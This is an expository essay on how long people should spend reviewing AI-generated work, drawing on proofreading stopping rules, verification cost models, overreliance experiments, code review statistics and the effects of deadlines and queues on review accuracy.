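The formula doesn't include the number of misprints found so far. Every misprint caught leaves one fewer in the text, but a large catch also suggests that the text had more to begin with. When the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, these effects cancel exactly, so the proofreader can fix the number of readings in advance. In an example from *Collective Proofreading and the Optimal Voting Rule* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2022), a text has 5 misprints on average and each reading catches half of those left.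 Each reading adds 0.1 to the total loss, and each missed misprint adds 1. The fifth reading should catch 0.16 misprints, which reduces the loss by more than the reading adds, but a sixth should catch only 0.08. The proofreader therefore stops after five readings, whether they have found two misprints or twelve.

If a text has a limited number of places where something can go wrong, finding more errors is a reason to stop sooner, because fewer places remain where another could be. Suppose a form has ten entries, each wrong with probability one half, each reading catches half of the remaining errors, and a missed error costs eight times as much as a reading. After four readings, the proofreader should stop if they have found six or more errors in total and otherwise read again. After five readings, they should stop if they have found two or more, and after six they should stop however many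 they have found. The figures in this example come from Kim and colleagues, whose formula has the proofreader stop about one reading earlier because it contains an extra factor of 1 − p.

Both cases assume that the proofreader knows how error-prone the text is, but a person reviewing an AI's report seldom knows this. In the manuscript with five misprints on average, a proofreader who is very unsure of that average might give it an exponential distribution with mean 5. Looking one step ahead, this proofreader should now stop after three readings if they have found nothing, after five if they have found five misprints, and after six if they have found twelve. Finding misprints is now a reason to keep reading, because it suggests that this text is worse than usual. A reviewer who finds two invented citations in an AI's report and approves it once they are fixed is ignoring evidence that the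 report contains more errors.

In *Stopping rules for proofreading*, Ferguson and Hardwick (1989) let the chance of catching a misprint change from one reading to the next. If later readings catch a smaller share of the remaining misprints, as they may when the reader grows used to the text, the rule of looking one step ahead is still optimal in the Poisson case. The rule can fail if later readings catch a larger share than early ones. For example, a code reviewer who skims the code first and finds little might decide that reviewing isn't worthwhile, even though running the program on the second pass would have found many errors.

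Ferguson and Hardwick also extended the model to misprints that differ in how easy they are to catch and how much harm they do if missed. Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project, notes in its *Confidence in Page Algorithm* that it would have to modify Ferguson and Hardwick's rule because some kinds of misprint are harder to detect than others.

Versions of this problem occur in auditing, debugging and estimating how many species live in a region. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) traced them to one result in sequential analysis that researchers in different fields kept rederiving.

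### Ignoring, trusting or verifying

Lijo's formula tells the reviewer to check for longer the worse the AI gets. In practice, people faced with a bad enough source give up on it. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, includes that option in a model of people who read research papers. Let ρ be a paper's credibility, the probability that it is correct. Using a correct paper brings a benefit B, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking a paper costs k and always reveals whether it is right. The reader's expected payoffs are:

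- 0 for ignoring the paper
- ρB − (1 − ρ)D for trusting it unchecked
- ρB − k for verifying it and using it only if it is correct

Verifying is better than ignoring when ρ is above k/B, and better than trusting when ρ is below 1 − k/D. The reader therefore verifies only papers of middling credibility. Suppose a wrong paper does twice as much damage as a correct one does good (B = 1, D = 2). If the effort of a check, k, is 0.2, the reader ignores papers with less than a 20% chance of being correct, trusts those above 90%, and verifies the rest. If k rises to 0.5, the reader verifies only papers between 50% and 75%, and once k reaches two thirds, the reader verifies none.

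The upper limit is a break-even rate like the one in Lijo's task with nine figures, where the reviewer should trust the draft if its chance of being wrong is below the cost of a full check divided by the cost of an escape. Kuhle adds the lower limit and explains why both limits move. AI makes papers easier to write, so more of them compete for the same amount of reader attention, which raises the effective cost of each check. The range that readers verify then shrinks from both ends, as they ignore unknown authors and stop checking established ones.

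Checks that miss some errors narrow the range further. If a check costing 0.2 caught only half of the wrong papers, the reader in the example would verify papers that were 60% to 80% likely to be correct, instead of 20% to 90%.

The model is purely theoretical, though Kuhle points to an experiment by Huber and colleagues on how reputation affects referees. When a paper listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it listed only a junior co-author. This shows that reputation changed the referees' verdicts, but not how long they spent checking.

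Instead of checking an AI's answer, a person can often do the task unaided. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who choose among solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer, and spending effort to verify it. One person interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using AI to find sources after it repeatedly invented research papers. This person had worked out that sifting through the inventions would take at least as long as finding real papers by hand.

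In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% selectively, and 11% never. The selective group mentioned the stakes and the risk of a wrong answer, which are the quantities in these models. But people may not describe their habits accurately, and "always verify" can mean anything from glancing at search results to reading the source.

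### Tests on people

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way, they should accept more wrong answers when checking is harder and fewer when mistakes have worse consequences. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that, in theory, even someone who would be right more often than the AI can rationally accept its answer if working the problem out alone takes more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

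The most thorough test is by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five studies with 731 people recruited online, who decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it, so that their opinion of the AI would not change during the test. The researchers measured the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

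In the first study, people accepted more wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted, and this route ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted in 50-by-50 mazes. Small mazes are easy to trace anyway, so highlighting saves little work there.

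The second study replaced the highlighted route with a written list of moves ("left, up, right" and so on). The list contained the same information but took far more effort to check, and people accepted more wrong suggestions with it than with the highlighting. In an exploratory comparison, people did no better with the list than with no explanation. In the third study, one version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, with three wrong suggestions each.

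These results fit the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, but another explanation is possible. A person who puts the same effort into every maze will miss more errors in a large one and catch more when a blue line marks the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured which suggestions people accepted, which doesn't show whether people chose to look less or looked just as hard and found less.

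The fourth study separates these explanations better because it changed only the pay. Each of its 114 participants solved large mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The estimated effect was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), measured on the statistical model's scale rather than in percentages. Highlighting the route had an estimated effect of 2.47 in the same study. Making errors easier to see seems to have had a larger effect than paying fifty times as much, though the comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate models.

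In the fifth study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The computer adjusted the lower payment until they had no clear preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written moves. They valued explanations most where explanations saved the most work, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

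The maze studies used low-stakes puzzles that some participants enjoyed, and the explanations always exposed the AI's errors, which an AI's explanation of its own work rarely does. Nobody seems to have repeated these studies directly, but de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) ran a similar test in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network in one experiment and corrected spelling and grammar in another. The AI's suggestions came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with full explanations and the most with none.

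Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, found the opposite in a board-style game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations helped people finish faster but did not reduce their excessive reliance on the system, and sometimes increased it. The cost-benefit account is consistent with this result if the explanations made answers easier to accept without making errors easier to find. But this is a weak defence unless researchers measure how much an explanation reduces the work of checking before they observe how people use it.

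Other experiments vary the stakes or the apparent risk. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), offering money for accuracy led to more correct answers with and without AI advice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants saw signs of how uncertain the AI was. When the sign applied to the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. Participants who saw no signs checked right and wrong answers about equally often. People seem to spend more effort where they expect more errors, but even with the signs, they did not search for about half of the wrong answers.

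Easier checking may also save time. *U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that helps people choose which statements in a long AI answer to check. Participants who used it finished in 22.3 minutes on average, compared with 28.8 minutes for those who saw only confidence ratings, and each check took 2.7 minutes instead of 3.5. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly, compared with 62.5%, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone was limited to five checks, so the experiment could not show whether people would use the saved time to check more statements or stop sooner.

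## How the length of an output changes the depth of review

The formula for the best checking time treats an output as a single place to search, which suits a short note. In a long report, a reviewer has to decide where to look as well as when to stop, because they can spend half an hour carefully checking the wrong section.

### Dividing time among the sections

Suppose a report has twelve sections and one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of them. A reviewer reading the flawed section takes five minutes on average to find the flaw. A reviewer with thirty minutes could spend that time in several ways.

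| How the reviewer spends thirty minutes | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes on each of the twelve sections | 39% |
| 5 minutes on each of the first six | 32% |
| 10 minutes on each of the first three | 22% |
| 30 minutes on the first section | 8% |

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each section they open finds 86% of the flaws there, but three quarters of the time the flaw is in one of the nine sections they never open. Spreading the time across all the sections works better because reviewers find flaws fastest in the first few minutes of each section.

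Some sections are usually riskier than others. Koopman's theory of search covers this case. As Lijo summarizes it, the searcher puts effort only where the target is likely enough, and leaves every place searched with the same chance of a miss. If p is the chance that the flaw is in a given section, v the minutes already spent there, and κ the mean search time for that section, then the next minute there finds the flaw with a probability of about

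p e^(−v/κ) / κ

and the reviewer should always work on the section where this is highest.

Suppose three of the twelve sections contain the calculations and each has a 20% chance of holding the flaw, while the other nine share the remaining 40%. The reviewer should first spend about 7.5 minutes on each calculation section, then divide the remaining time evenly among all twelve. In thirty minutes this finds the flaw 53% of the time, compared with 39% for an even spread. Reading only the calculation sections does almost as well, at 52%. Skipping most of a report can therefore be sensible, but only for a reviewer who knows where flaws tend to be. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any section, reading only the calculation sections finds it 22% of the time.

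Dividing review time evenly also works badly when each section takes time to understand. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer says of very large code changes that "you have to build all this context around what's changing". Suppose a reader has thirty minutes for twelve equally risky sections and needs two minutes to understand each one before they can look for flaws. An even split leaves half a minute of searching per section and finds the flaw 10% of the time. Reading only five sections, for six minutes each, finds it 23% of the time.

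The calculation also doesn't account for inconsistencies between sections, such as a total in section 2 that disagrees with a table in section 9. A reader may spend enough time on each figure and still not notice that they disagree.

### Whether flaws multiply with length

A longer report doesn't always warrant a longer review. It depends on how the number of flaws grows with length. The repair times below are those of the short note in the previous section, where a flaw takes 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and 600 minutes if the reviewer misses it.

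Suppose first that the whole twelve-section report has a 10% chance of containing one flaw. A reviewer who spreads their time evenly spends only a twelfth of it in the flawed section, so the mean search time is 60 minutes instead of 5. The break-even error rate rises to 60 ÷ 590, or 10.2%. This is above the actual rate of 10%, so the reviewer does better not to check at all.

If each section has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw, each should get 12.3 minutes of review, as a separate short note would. The whole report then takes about 148 minutes.

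| Sections | Best total time if the whole report has a 10% chance of one flaw | Best total time if each section has a 10% chance of a flaw | Flaws left per 100 reports, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 min | 12 min | 0.8 |
| 2 | 18 min | 25 min | 1.7 |
| 4 | 22 min | 49 min | 3.4 |
| 8 | 16 min | 99 min | 6.8 |
| 12 | 0 min | 148 min | about 10 |

If an output has at most one flaw, the best review gets longer as the output grows to about four sections, then gets shorter, because each added section makes it less likely that the reviewer is checking the one with the flaw. If the number of flaws grows with the output's length, the best review grows in proportion to that length.

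In both short and long reports, the reviewer stops checking a section when another minute on it would save less than a minute of later work. This leaves the same small risk of a missed flaw in every section. A longer report has more sections, so even a reviewer who always stops at the right point will approve more flaws in it.

These totals assume that each flaw that escapes review adds 600 minutes. If the client instead sends the whole report back once, and this adds 600 minutes however many flaws the report contains, the lowest total for the report with independent flaws falls only slightly, to about 142 minutes.

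Some flaws appear throughout an output. If an AI has misread thousands as millions on every page, a reviewer can find the mistake in any section, so the mean search time stays at 5 minutes. At a 10% error rate, the best review time is then 12.3 minutes for a report of any length.

A manager who knows only that one output in ten has a flaw can't work out how long a review should take. If that figure comes from one-page notes, and flaws arise independently on each page, then 72% of twelve-page reports will have at least one. For most real reports, the share is probably between 10% and 72%, since a draft with flaws in one section is likely to have them in others.

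### More checks, more chances to go wrong

The search model assumes that a reviewer never mistakes sound work for flawed work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. In their model, an AI claims, for example, that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and a person tests the claim with a series of small checks. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

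Even when the claim is true, the AI may fail to supply what a check needs, or the person may carry out the check wrongly. Let a be the chance that the AI responds adequately, c the chance that the person carries out the check correctly, and w the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. If these stay the same throughout a review of n checks, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − w)]^n

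chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)^n

More checks give better protection against a false claim but also give a true claim more chances to fail. In one of the paper's examples, a false claim passes a correct check 20% of the time, the AI always responds adequately, and the person starts at 98.5% reliability and loses a tenth of a percentage point with each check. The aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any review of two to eleven checks guarantees both. One check could let through 21% of false claims, and twelve checks no longer guarantee that 80% of true claims survive.

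When an output is longer, each check is less likely to find a given error. Suppose a schedule has to meet 12 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random each time. A schedule that violates one requirement then passes a correct check 11 times out of 12. If the reviewer is 98.5% reliable, it takes 35 checks to keep the chance of accepting that schedule to at most 5%, and a sound schedule is guaranteed only a 59% chance of passing them all. With 120 requirements, it takes 364 checks, and a sound schedule's guaranteed chance of passing falls below 1%.

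These are worst cases, in which every slip on a sound schedule leads to a rejection. Most people would look again at a failed check before rejecting anything. A reviewer who can work through the whole list also needs no more than 12 or 120 checks. But even with 120 checks at 98.5% reliability, the chance of at least one slip is 84%.

Zhang and colleagues describe a second drawback of longer reviews. If the reviewer has a fixed amount of effort, a longer review leaves less for each check, so each becomes less reliable. In their illustration, increasing the total effort ninefold, from 20 units to 180, extends the longest review that meets both targets only from four checks to ten.

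Breaking a review into parts can still work better when checking everything at once is too hard. In another example, a person multiplies two matrices by hand to test an AI's answer and gets the multiplication right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong answer could pass 6.2% of the time. Five simpler randomized checks with the same total effort reduce that to 3.3%. The advantage disappears if the full multiplication is half as demanding as the example assumes. No people took part in the study, so it doesn't estimate how many checks a real reviewer can manage.

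### How long a careful review takes

The best figure for how long it takes to review long professional work comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. The tasks include reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, and some come with many reference files. Lijo notes that on the 220 public tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review it.

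Review time limits how much time AI can save. GPT-5, the model in Lijo's calculation, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft in full, the work takes at least 113.5 minutes, so it can be at most 3.56 times as fast as unaided work, even if every draft is perfect. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a newer one that drafted instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7, unless its drafts were also quicker to check. For a firm to get this kind of work done ten times as fast, each review can take at most 36 minutes, a third of the time the experts took.

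The 109 minutes are grading time, which may differ from how long people spend reviewing at work. Patwardhan and colleagues paid experts to compare unlabelled pieces of work and explain their preferences in detail. A manager approving one report has less to compare and may have less patience. The study also did not measure what the graders missed, so we can't tell from the figure how long it takes to find every flaw. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, though some of the disagreement may have been about style and layout, which they also judged.

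### Large code changes and the review they get

Software teams have the best records of how reviewers handle long outputs, because their review tools log every comment. Teams used to review code in formal inspections, with meetings and assigned roles. Now a developer usually submits a change, known as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it when they have time.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 47% said that the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Among developers who had also reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 60% said this happened more often than it used to, and 13% said less often. In this group, 47% also said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common, and 19% said they had become less common. Asked how they had adapted, 57%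 said they had become more selective about which parts of a change they looked at.

These are recollections, and only about 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it. Line counts give weaker evidence that AI makes changes larger. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared changes by AI agents with changes by people and found little difference in the number of lines added. People removed more lines (25.5 on average, compared with 16.6 for agents), and the agents' code was more repetitive. Both findings could be right, because a few very large changes can take up most of a reviewer's week without raising the average much, and the survey is also more recent. Developers in the survey also said that people who submit changes are now less often able to explain them, which would make a change of any size harder to read.

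*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. With each additional file, the odds that a given file would receive a comment fell by 8.7%. Going from two files to twelve therefore lowers each file's odds by about 60%, but because there are six times as many files, the number that receive comments still at least doubles. Reviewers seem to give larger changes more attention in total but less per file. If every file brings its own risk of a flaw, total attention should grow in proportion to the number of files. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer who reads a file and finds nothing wrong may not comment.

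The same study also compared the size of a change with later bug fixes, but a team would be unwise to set its size limit from the results. Surprisingly, more than 60% of files from changes of two or three files turned up in a later bug fix, compared with 35% from changes of ten files and over 59% from changes of twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, but they warn against treating ten files as ideal. The overall correlation between size and later fixes was only 0.017. They counted a file as flawed if the next pull request to touch it fixed a bug in it, and they identified fixes by words such as "fix" and "error". This method marked 57% of files as flawed, which is implausibly high for a rate of missed bugs.

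AI-written changes don't always get less human attention than other changes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. A human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. So the 61% seems to reflect which projects use agents more than how reviewers treat them. However, human comments on the agents' work were more often instructions to an AI tool. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Neither comparison separates large changes from small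 ones.

### Skimming or stopping early

A reviewer can skim all of a long output or stop reading partway through. Comment counts can't distinguish the two, because a skimmed file and an unread file can both have no comments. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) came closer by recording which files were on the reviewer's screen. The experiment predates AI coding agents, but its question about attention still applies.

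In the experiment, 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The first and last files each contained a planted flaw, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One flaw was a condition that missed a case described in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other flaw was a missing "break" statement. When its file came first, 26 of 50 people found it (52%), compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

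Participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. As a rough estimate, the exponential detection curve predicts that if 52% of people find the missing "break" in 8.58 minutes, 41% will find it in 6.09, close to the 43% who did. For the missed case, the curve predicts a fall from 61% to 49%, about half of the actual drop. Tiredness or a full working memory could explain the rest, but so could chance, since that group had only 50 people.

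Participants seem to have skimmed rather than stopped reviewing. Many read the last file closely enough to find its flaw, and on average participants spent 71% as long on it as on the first. But Fregnan and colleagues kept only people who completed every step, and removed those who both left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. The people excluded were the most likely to have stopped early. The change under review was also short, about 250 lines.

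File order also seems to affect what reviewers notice in ordinary work, whatever the files contain. In 219,476 pull requests, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for how many lines had changed and whether the file was a test. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) also reports a weak link between a file's position and the comments it received. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an evaluation in which 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments when a tool reordered the files.

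The evidence supports skimming most directly. Early stopping probably happens too, since so many changes have no recorded review and more than half of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said they now choose what to look at. It is unclear how common early stopping is, because reviewers may have read some of the changes carefully without commenting. For long AI-written reports, a firm would need to know how much time reviewers spend on each section, because the total would be thirty minutes both for the reviewer who finds 39% of flaws and for the one who finds 22%.

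## What deadlines and full queues do to review

Reviewers often can't choose how long they spend on an output. A client may want the report by noon, or forty more outputs may be waiting. The reviewer then has to give a verdict on less evidence than they would like, or not give one.

### Trading accuracy for speed

In the drift diffusion model, people hurry by lowering their decision threshold, and each further cut reduces accuracy more than the last. The figures below are for a reviewer whose drift rate and noise are both 1.

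| Distance between boundaries | Correct verdicts | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

Moving the boundaries from 4 apart to 3 saves 0.57 units of time and lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, while moving them from 2 apart to 1 saves about as much time but lowers accuracy by 15 points. A manager who asks a careful team to speed up a little may see hardly any harm and wrongly expect the next request to do as little.

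The loss may be larger, because these figures assume that people take in the material as well when hurried as when not. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) tested that assumption in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, where people judged the brightness of images. Stressing speed lowered both the threshold for deciding and the quality of the evidence people gathered. A rushed reviewer may therefore make fewer checks and learn less from each.

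### Whether thresholds fall as time runs out

A reviewer with a deadline could lower the threshold for approval from the start, or begin with the usual one and relax it as the deadline approaches. Suppose the reviewer who wanted ten clean checks before approving a brief has time for only six. After six clean checks the chance of a flaw is 3.8%, still above this reviewer's normal 2% limit. A reviewer who keeps to that limit runs out of time without reaching a verdict, and what happens to the brief depends on the default, while one who relaxes the limit as the deadline approaches approves the brief at 3.8%.

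*Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2008) shows that when missing a deadline carries a penalty, the best policy is to require less evidence for a decision as time passes. People who are unsure when time will run out should start lowering that requirement earlier.

Psychologists disagree about whether people lower their threshold for evidence the longer they spend on a decision. If they do, slow decisions should be less accurate than quick ones, and they often are. But a fixed threshold can produce the same pattern when some items are harder than others, since people take longer on hard items and get more of them wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to fit both models to the full spread of response times.

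*Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015) used data from humans and monkeys in three kinds of task to test whether the threshold, the amount of evidence needed for a decision, stays fixed or falls over time. Overall, fixed thresholds explained the data better, though the result varied with the procedure and possibly with how much practice the subjects had. In *Speed Accuracy Trade-off Under Response Deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014), people had 0.8 or 1 second to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. If their thresholds had fallen optimally, their accuracy should have dropped to chance just before the deadline. It declined only slightly, and a model with a fixed threshold could account for the decline.

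Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Global Gain Modulation Generates Time-Dependent Urgency During Perceptual Choice in Humans*. Their participants needed less evidence to choose as a deadline approached, and brain recordings showed a growing push to respond that did not depend on the evidence.

In *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (2017), Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues avoided some of the fitting problem by giving participants the evidence in separate pieces. They knew what each participant had seen before deciding, so they could estimate the threshold more directly. Across six experiments, participants made their thresholds fall more or less steeply, whichever would earn them more, though they did not match the ideal.

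This last design is the closest to reviewing, because a reviewer also collects results one at a time and can see how much time is left. Karşılar and colleagues suggested that decisions lasting about a second may be too short for people to adjust midway, which would not apply to a review lasting several minutes. Falling thresholds are therefore plausible in review, although these experiments differ too much from reading a report to establish this. If reviewers relax as a deadline nears, approvals from the last few minutes are worth rechecking, but if they lower their standard at the outset, an approval given with an hour to spare may be just as weak.

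### Why a queue works like a deadline

A queue limits review time even if no individual output has a deadline. A reviewer who works 480 minutes a day and receives 120 AI-written notes has four minutes for each. Spending twelve minutes on one note takes eight minutes from the others or leaves two of them unread.

Some researchers therefore assume that people maximise reward per unit of time, counting the time between decisions as well as the time spent deciding. If the reviewer in the table above earns one point for each correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, then

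reward rate = share correct ÷ (decision time + time until the next output)

With a gap of 10 units of time before the next output, the rate is highest when the boundaries are 2.9 apart, and 95% of verdicts are correct. With a gap of 1 unit, the best distance is 0.8, and 69% are correct. With no gap, the rate is highest when the reviewer guesses instantly. A quota of verdicts per hour therefore rewards careless review most when the queue is full, unless wrong verdicts carry a large enough penalty. People who have a few minutes to rate each pair of answers for model training face the same pressure.

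People don't seem to follow this incentive fully. In *Do Humans Produce the Speed-Accuracy Trade-off That Maximizes Reward Rate?* (2010), Bogacz, Hu and colleagues found that participants were on average slower and more accurate than the reward-maximizing rule predicts. Only the 30 to 50% who earned the most fit it well. Many people apparently care about being right even when it earns them fewer points. This should protect review somewhat, though managers can weaken that protection by tracking speed.

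### When to move on to the next output

Ecologists have studied a similar problem in animals that feed in patches. As an animal eats the berries on a bush, the next berry takes longer to find, but moving to another bush also takes time. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal Foraging, the Marginal Value Theorem*, proved that the animal does best to leave a bush when its rate of finding food there drops to the average rate it can achieve across the whole habitat, including travel time.

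For a reviewer, the food is flaws and each output is a bush. Let w be the minutes needed to open the next note and understand what it is about. If all the notes are alike, the reviewer who wants to find the most flaws per hour should move on after t minutes, where

q e^(−t/κ) / κ = q [1 − e^(−t/κ)] / (t + w)

The left side is the rate of finding flaws in this note after t minutes, and the right side is the average rate over the queue. The error rate q appears on both sides and cancels, so when every note has the same error rate, the best time to spend on each doesn't depend on what that rate is. It does depend on switching time. With the usual mean search time of 5 minutes, the reviewer should leave a note after 2.9 minutes if switching takes one minute, and after 5.7 minutes if it takes five.

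With one minute of switching between notes and a 10% error rate, this reviewer finds 0.68 flaws an hour. A reviewer who spends the 12.3 minutes per note that Lijo's formula recommends finds 0.41. But 5.6% of the notes the faster reviewer checks go out with a flaw, compared with 0.85% for the slower one. Which reviewer does better depends on what happens to the notes still in the queue at the end of the day. If they go out unread, the faster reviewer stops more flawed notes from going out. If they wait until somebody reads them, the faster reviewer clears the queue sooner but lets more flawed notes through.

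Under the theorem, a reviewer whose notes differ in risk should spend longer on the riskier ones and move on from each once the rate of finding flaws has dropped to the same level. The reviewer therefore needs a way to tell which notes are risky. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed used to go easier on coworkers who usually wrote working code. Now that anyone's code may come from an AI, the developer said, every change needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

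*When Is It Time to Move to the Next Raspberry Bush?* (Wolfe, 2013) tested the theorem by having people pick berries on a screen. They left each bush at roughly the predicted point when the bushes were similar, but deviated strongly from the prediction when the bushes varied in quality. This is discouraging for mixed queues, though the tasks differ because reviewers can't see what they have missed, while berry pickers can see what they have collected.

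### Four minutes for a short note

The reviewer with 120 notes a day has the equivalent of a four-minute deadline. In the short-note example built on Lijo's model, with a 10% error rate and a mean search time of 5 minutes, four minutes of looking finds 55% of the flaws. If the note goes out whenever the reviewer has found nothing, the escape rate is

10% × e^(−4/5) = 4.5%

compared with 0.85% when the reviewer has time for the best review. The limit saves 8.3 minutes of checking per note but raises the average total, including later work, from 18.3 minutes to 31.5. It would pay only if cleaning up after an escape took less than about four hours, and here it takes ten.

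In the same example, one more minute of checking after the four-minute limit would find a flaw in 0.8% of notes and save an average of 4.8 minutes of later work per note. A firm that imposes this limit to save money is therefore adding nearly five minutes of later work to avoid that one minute of checking.

Suppose instead that a note goes back to its author unless the reviewer has confirmed that it is sound. Searching for four minutes without finding a problem doesn't confirm that, so the results for the 100 notes change completely.

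| | Best review, no limit | Four minutes, approval by default | Four minutes, rejection by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed notes approved | 0.85 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Flawed notes caught by the reviewer | 9.15 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Notes sent back with no flaw found | 0 | 0 | 94.5 |
| Sound notes among those sent back | 0 | 0 | 90 |

In this example, rejection by default lets no flawed note through because it approves nothing. A flaw remains in 4.8% of the notes where the reviewer has found nothing after four minutes, so approving one of them leads to an average of 28.5 minutes of later work. Rejection is the better default if returning the note takes less time than that in total, including any extra checking and repairs. If the author has to spend an hour proving that a sound note is sound, approval is the better default, though still a bad one.

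A more workable rule would approve a note once the chance of a remaining flaw falls below a set level, and return it if time runs out first. With a limit of 0.85%, the reviewer must search for 12.8 minutes without finding a flaw, so no ordinary note could pass in four minutes. A note could pass in that time if its flaws took an average of about a minute and a half to find. Authors who want approval would then have a reason to link figures to their sources and keep notes short. They have no such reason under approval by default, because notes that are hard to check pass more easily.

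If 94 notes in 100 are returned and come back for another review, the reviewer has even less time for each and may start approving notes just to clear them. Changing what happens when time runs out does little if the reviewer can still click "approve" without reading. Many software teams already require an approval before a change goes in, and their reviewers give it, but one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

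### How much work reviewers now have

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per change rose 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. If both increases apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. Meta's staff published these figures to explain why the company built a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. The figures don't include how long reviewers spent reading.

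Many reviewers have struggled with this growth. In Newman and colleagues' 24 interviews, every interviewee mentioned trouble keeping up with the volume and pace. In their survey, which drew 2,590 responses, 56% of those who could compare said that keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Also, 42% felt more pressure to review faster, and 13% felt less. Interviewees blamed impatient code authors, as well as managers who counted merged changes or planned around how fast AI writes code without allowing time for review.

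Using AI for review did not seem to relieve the pressure. Respondents who had used it reported slightly more difficulty with volume than those who had not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. Newman and colleagues deliberately recruited most interviewees from among the busiest reviewers in two large code repositories, so the interviews overrepresent heavy workloads.

Review logs from another company come closer to showing what people do under such a load. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

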